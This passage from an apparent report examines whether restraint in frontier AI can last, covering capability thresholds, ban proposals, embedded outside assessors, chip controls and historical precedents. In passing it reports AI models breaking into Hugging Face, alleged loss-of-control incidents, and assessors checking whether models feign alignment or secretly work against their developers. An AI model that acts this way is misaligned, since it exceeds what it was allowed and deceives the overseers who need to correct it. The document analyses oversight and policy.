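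Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on a fixed sample of its own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they would be. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.0.

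A limit based on perplexity would have the advantage of restraining building as well as release, because developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before a model has learned to act as an agent. But Exame points out that companies test on different data, and that later training can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. A shared test would also need text that no developer had seen, because a model can memorise a passage and then predict it perfectly. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is not enough and wants to combine it with other measurements.

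Limiting the computation used in training is the more familiar approach. A 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which weakens the case for such limits. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, though he thought computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for research.

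A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker every year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a fifth each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the limit. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would catch many harmless systems. They could instead measure capability directly, but that is harder to do before a model exists.

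### Calls for a ban

Some people think pacing is not enough because they doubt that anyone will learn to control a far more capable system in the next few years. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

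These conditions resemble those an international summit set for gene-edited babies in 2015, and have the same weakness, since the statement does not specify who would decide that they had been met. Supporters have since worked out more detailed versions. In one, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that capped the computation used in training, tracked AI chips to detect cheating, and restricted research into making AI more capable. Kaplan's findings suggest why such a treaty would have to cover research, because a cap on computation alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms. But inspectors can count chips in a data centre far more easily than find out what a few researchers are trying on a small computer.

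Whether pacing is enough depends largely on how much a year or two of extra safety research could achieve. Amodei thinks it could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong, pacing would only delay the danger a little, and only a rule for where to stop would help.

### Objections to slowing down

Some critics deny that the danger is serious. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", as CBS News reports, and President Trump called such fears a "hoax". Huang might lose chip sales in a slowdown, and Amodei owns shares in Anthropic, but these interests are only reasons to check their arguments. Neither remark addresses the Hugging Face incident, which shows that developers can lose control of their systems, though it does not prove that extinction is likely.

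David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised Trump on AI, accepted that caution was sensible but thought the warnings were "becoming a panic". He said AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. OpenAI's pauses show that they sometimes do. But the companies' leaders say this will not be enough, and Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

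Other critics distrust the proposed remedy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator behaving well but includes no way to ensure that. Freedom Bunker also reports that Le Pogam fears the leading companies would write the rules and use them to shut out newcomers. Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare most small companies but could still make it harder for one to reach the frontier.

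The hardest objection to slowing down concerns China. Amodei hoped that a slowdown would gain a year or two, but he also wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using up that whole lead would still gain less time than he wants, so China would have to slow down too or the United States would have to hold it back. Amodei wants to seek an agreement while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

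These aims conflict. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called it "morally binding", meaning nobody could enforce it in court.

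## What makes restraint last, and whether AI has it

The AI companies that slowed down in 2026 can speed up again whenever they choose. Other kinds of restraint have lasted for decades, sometimes despite great sacrifice. How long restraint lasts depends partly on institutions, meaning who has the power to refuse and what they gain or lose by refusing. It also depends on how easy the technology is to detect, copy and take back.

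### Why organisations drop AI systems

Most of the AI systems that organisations abandon are far more modest than a frontier model, but they show what makes people stop in practice. In a literature review, Chappidi and Singh identified six kinds of reason for abandoning a system. They then looked for those reasons in two sets of cases. The first was 91 abandoned systems that they found in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. The second came from a survey of 28 people who work on AI, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not.

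| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, staff, critics or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 9 |

Many cases had several reasons, so each column adds up to more than its number of cases. These counts come from the paper's summary table. The figures in the paper's text differ for four of the database rows, most of all for organisational dynamics (3 in the text, 10 in the table).

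The columns differ largely because of where the cases came from. A system usually enters an incident database because somebody has complained about it in public, so most entries involve ethics. Organisations had launched 85 per cent of these systems before dropping them. A project that a team quietly gives up because its data are poor will probably never appear in such a database. The survey picked up more of those early failures, but its 28 volunteers, recruited through professional networks, are not a representative sample, and some may have preferred not to describe unethical work. Neither column shows what share of abandoned AI projects was dropped for ethical reasons.

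Many suspended systems also return. Chappidi and Singh excluded some database cases for this reason. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later ran them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest. Several people in the survey expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects once they had more time or staff.

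The reason for stopping therefore affects how long a stop lasts. A team that stopped because the work was too expensive will probably start again when it gets cheaper, unless someone has found another reason to refuse. Few of the people surveyed knew of a formal process that could produce such a reason, since most said their organisations had no set way of deciding whether to build a system.

### People with the power to refuse

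In the three cases that AI Impacts studied most closely, restraint lasted because people who could refuse had little to gain from going ahead. These cases may not be typical, because the group chose them from a much longer list. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also names chlorofluorocarbons, nanotechnology and airships, among others, as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

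The first case is geoengineering with reflective particles. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could afford to do this alone, but none has.

Scientists and campaigners prevented geoengineering without any formal power over governments. Before 2006, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, wrote about it, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year, but experiments remained blocked. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so public agencies rarely fund it, and environmental groups persuaded officials to turn down the two outdoor experiments that researchers had proposed since 2010.

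A norm upheld by a small profession can thus collapse when one respected member breaks it. It also does little to restrain people outside the profession. A start-up with private money, for example, doesn't need a research grant or the approval of climate scientists. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) reports that local opposition has stopped many experiments and that Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, but that private companies have begun deploying the technology on a small scale.

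The second case is nuclear power, where countries with access to the same technology made different choices. AI Impacts found that France, which gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, announced its main building programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. Opponents had few chances to block it. In Italy, by contrast, the public voted against nuclear power in a referendum after the Chernobyl accident, and 94 per cent of voters rejected a return to it in 2011.

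In the United States, the refusal came mostly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept adding safety rules, some of them while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have finished only two of the reactors they have started since 1978.

Restraint can last without being wise. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost about $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from avoided waste and accident risk, was about $0.2 billion a year.

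A government can also overrule its regulator. In April 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described how technology companies' search for power for AI had revived interest in nuclear reactors. The next month, President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that weakening nuclear rules to power AI may lead officials to accept more risk from radiation. If so, demand for AI is helping to undo restraint on nuclear power.

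### Why review boards say no

AI Impacts' third case is human challenge trials. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve medical research on people. Congress created these boards in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) explains that the boards don't have to justify their decisions and researchers cannot appeal them.

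Researchers get the credit if a study leads to a discovery, but people blame the board that approved it if it harms a volunteer. Hardly anyone blames the board for blocking a study that would have saved lives, because nobody can identify the people who would have lived. AI Impacts calls this "asymmetric justice".

Suppose a study has a 95 per cent chance of doing good worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of doing harm worth 20. Its expected value is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so it should go ahead. A board that takes all the blame for harm and gets no credit for benefit expects to lose 1 by approving the study and nothing by refusing. It will refuse, or ask for more precautions until the chance of harm is close to zero.

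A company can have the opposite incentive. Suppose a product is equally likely to do good worth 10 or harm worth 20, so its expected value to the world is −5. If the company keeps half of any benefit and bears a tenth of any harm, it expects to gain 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 by going ahead. A board and a company can therefore make opposite mistakes even when they agree about the risks.

Caution in testing covid vaccines had serious drawbacks. AI Impacts estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months, which in the United States alone would have prevented about 20,000 deaths by one method of calculation and 90,000 to 110,000 by another. Its case study concludes that an earlier vaccine would probably have earned Pfizer or Moderna billions of dollars more, though its summary of the three cases is less certain about this. The boards could ignore any extra profits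 because they had no share in them.

AI Impacts suggests considering similar boards for AI safety. A board this cautious would be a poor judge of ordinary AI products, most of which can do only limited harm. It would be much better suited to judging a system that might endanger everyone, because wrongly refusing such a system would forgo some years of benefit, while wrongly approving it could do irreversible harm.

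In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the case studies, argues that ordinary regulation has stopped progress in single industries while the rest of society carried on. He disagrees with writers who think that stopping AI for long would take a worldwide police state. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation ruins one of these centres, the work usually doesn't move abroad.

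Heninger concedes that most of his evidence covers about 50 years, and that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing others from copying it. He thinks that to last longer than a generation, an institution has to persuade the next generation that it is worth keeping. That is harder if the next generation remembers only the drawbacks. People who never saw the accidents or scandals behind a rule may regard it as pointless paperwork.

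### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders examine their work much more closely. As late as June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

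On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

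Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set for anyone evaluating frontier models. Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence, access to information about training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. So far only METR has the highest level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

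In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This was a reasonable worry, but the redactions meant outsiders had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

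Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but it can't ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

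OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If other employees approach the assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

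Mother Jones objects that the investigation is not truly independent because OpenAI decides so much about what the assessors examine. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this objection. Experts have raised a similar concern about Anthropic, since both companies choose their own assessors.

The assessors' most important limit is that they can describe a danger but can't stop a model. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator can order the bank to change. The AI assessors must rely on publicity to persuade a company, its investors or a government to act.

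Even so, the assessors make other kinds of restraint more feasible. If only the company knows what it is training, a government can't enforce a limit and rivals can't trust each other to keep one. Courts may also use what assessors publish. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, but the prospect of one can make a company more careful beforehand.

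### Four technologies compared

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can design rules. How well any rules would work depends on features of the technology as well as the people enforcing them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
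| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few, since industry uses many of the ingredients | Few, apart from samples of some germs | Advanced chips for training, far fewer for running a copy |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Low for a crude attack, high for an arsenal | Moderate and falling | Very high at the frontier, falling fast behind it |
| Visibility to inspectors | High | Moderate | Low | High for large data centres, low for what they are doing |
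| Civilian value | Electricity, which needs no bombs | Large in industry, very small for the weapons themselves | Large in medicine, often from the same research | Very large, from the same models that carry the risk |
| Ease of copying | Knowledge spreads, but each bomb needs new material | Recipes spread, but each batch needs ingredients | Germs multiply by themselves | Almost free for anyone with the weights |
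| Possibility of recall | Owners can dismantle warheads | Owners can destroy stocks | Very poor once a contagious germ spreads | Good while the developer holds the only copies, none after publication |
| Number of builders | Nine states | Many states and some small groups | Many laboratories have the basic skills | A few companies at the frontier, dozens behind them |

Governments can restrict a dangerous technology by controlling the scarce materials it needs. Hardly anyone can obtain plutonium, however well they know the physics. But controls on chemical ingredients have to let most buyers through, because factories need the chemicals to make ordinary products.

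When a technology is hard and expensive to build, fewer people have to agree to hold back, but building it usually gets easier and cheaper. Making a virus from synthetic DNA once took a rare combination of skill and money, but after the horsepox experiment more people knew how to do it.

Restraint also lasts longer when cheating is visible, because each side can hold back without fearing that the other is secretly going ahead. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, but the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme behind civilian institutes. AI is somewhere between the two. A large data centre is hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine.

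A technology's civilian value makes restraint harder when people can't keep the benefit without the danger. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up nerve gas but kept their chemical industries, and Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program but kept its reactors. An AI company can't separate the two so easily, because the skill that lets a model repair software also lets it break into software. The company can refuse some requests or customers, but the model it makes money from still has the dangerous ability.

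If a technology is easy to copy, restraint has to succeed before release. Stealing a bomb design saved a government time, but the government still had to build factories. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

How much harm a mistaken release does depends on whether the developer can recall the technology. A company can withdraw a model it hosts itself, so it can release that model on weaker evidence of safety than it would need for open weights. But recall works only if somebody notices the harm in time and the model has not already done something irreversible.

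Restraint is harder to sustain with more builders because any one of them can undo the restraint of all the others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons because its development spans tens of firms and countries. That is true of AI in general, but a rule that covered only the most capable models would have to bind far fewer developers. It would have to extend to the others later, when their models reach the same abilities.

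### Concentrated chips and falling costs

The best physical reason to think restraint could last in AI is that few companies make the necessary equipment. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips and that TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments could therefore limit who gets enough chips to train a frontier model.

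The largest data centres are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

AI Frontiers nonetheless doubts that controlling chips can restrain AI the way controlling uranium restrains nuclear weapons. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, and in time they may catch up. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models. But running a model is easier than training one at the frontier, so this doesn't show that China has closed the gap.

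The contrast with uranium is also less sharp than AI Frontiers suggests. Uranium ore is fairly common but the industrial capacity to enrich it is scarce, much as advanced chips are scarce although sand is common. The larger difference comes after the first bomb or model is built. Every additional bomb needs more enriched uranium or plutonium, but a model can be copied without new training. Control over chips can therefore delay the first dangerous model much better than it can stop copies from spreading.

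Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material because they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this in a 2024 study that proposes using chips to govern AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Baker, whose work is also in the review, is more hopeful, arguing that inspectors could reduce the problem to a size they have managed with nuclear weapons if they concentrated on hardware and prepared their methods in advance.

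Falling costs weaken restraint even if controls on chips work. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, scoring 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall.

These are the costs of using a model, but training gets cheaper as well. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a fifth each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $8 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Thousands of companies can afford that, compared with the handful that can spend $1 billion on one run. An agreement among today's leading developers would then cover only a small part of those able to build an equally capable model.

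Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. That is plausible if the pause covers most AI research. But if it covers only the largest models, companies would still have strong reasons to make smaller ones more efficient, and what they discover might later help someone build a large model.

Commercial value also works against restraint in AI. AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could of geoengineering or nuclear power, where most of the benefit goes to the public. Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in a few months by April 2026, which supports this. An AI company that holds back gives up its own income, and its investors, staff and customers will notice.

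### How far history applies to AI

Matthijs Maas's list of unbuilt technologies is among the best evidence that restraint is possible. In his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, he named three features that seem to have helped actors hold back on their own: long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, control of the work by one institution, and public dislike of the technology. But he thought these were absent or weaker in AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that had made joint bans on weapons possible.

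The first of these doubts looks stronger in 2026. The nuclear-powered aircraft earned nothing during its 15 years of development, so Kennedy could cancel it without taking a product away from anyone, but AI companies sell each model while they work on the next. The second doubt also holds, because no single institution could cancel frontier AI as Kennedy did the aircraft.

The third looks weaker. Mother Jones describes approval of OpenAI's technology as plummeting after months of security failures, and public fear has been among the stronger forces for restraint elsewhere. But that fear is hard to steer. AI Impacts notes that much of the public took the Chernobyl disaster as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than build safer reactors. An AI accident might lead to a careful limit on dangerous systems, or to a ban on something visible and fairly harmless.

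Other writers think comparing AI with nuclear weapons is misleading. AI Frontiers gives three reasons: AI has uses across the economy, it has no scarce input that governments can withhold as they can enriched uranium, and its strategic value rises gradually. Even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model is just less useful than a new one. AI Frontiers favors building instead on the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

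Such standards suit most uses of AI, and many already exist. They are less suited to a system that could escape its developer's control during training, before there is a product to inspect. AI Frontiers also allows that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, so that the value of AI would no longer rise gradually. It considers this idea ambiguous and unproven, but the case for drastic restraint is mostly about such systems.

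Hatz agrees that nuclear technology and AI differ greatly but defends the comparison, because people can learn from a precedent without copying it. Finding out why an inspection system for uranium would fail for software is useful in itself. The early proposals for international control of atomic energy also make it easier to discuss equally ambitious ideas for AI, and one study in the review revives the proposal for international control.

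In 1946 the United States offered to place nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. According to one explanation that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union saw the offer as a way to preserve American dominance, and both governments accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty later, once each could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear powers. This explanation is relevant to any agreement between the United States and China.

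Proposals to slow AI meet similar suspicion. Chinese state media called Amodei's proposed slowdown an attempt to hold China back, while the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, argues that China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like and what they would gain from holding back together.
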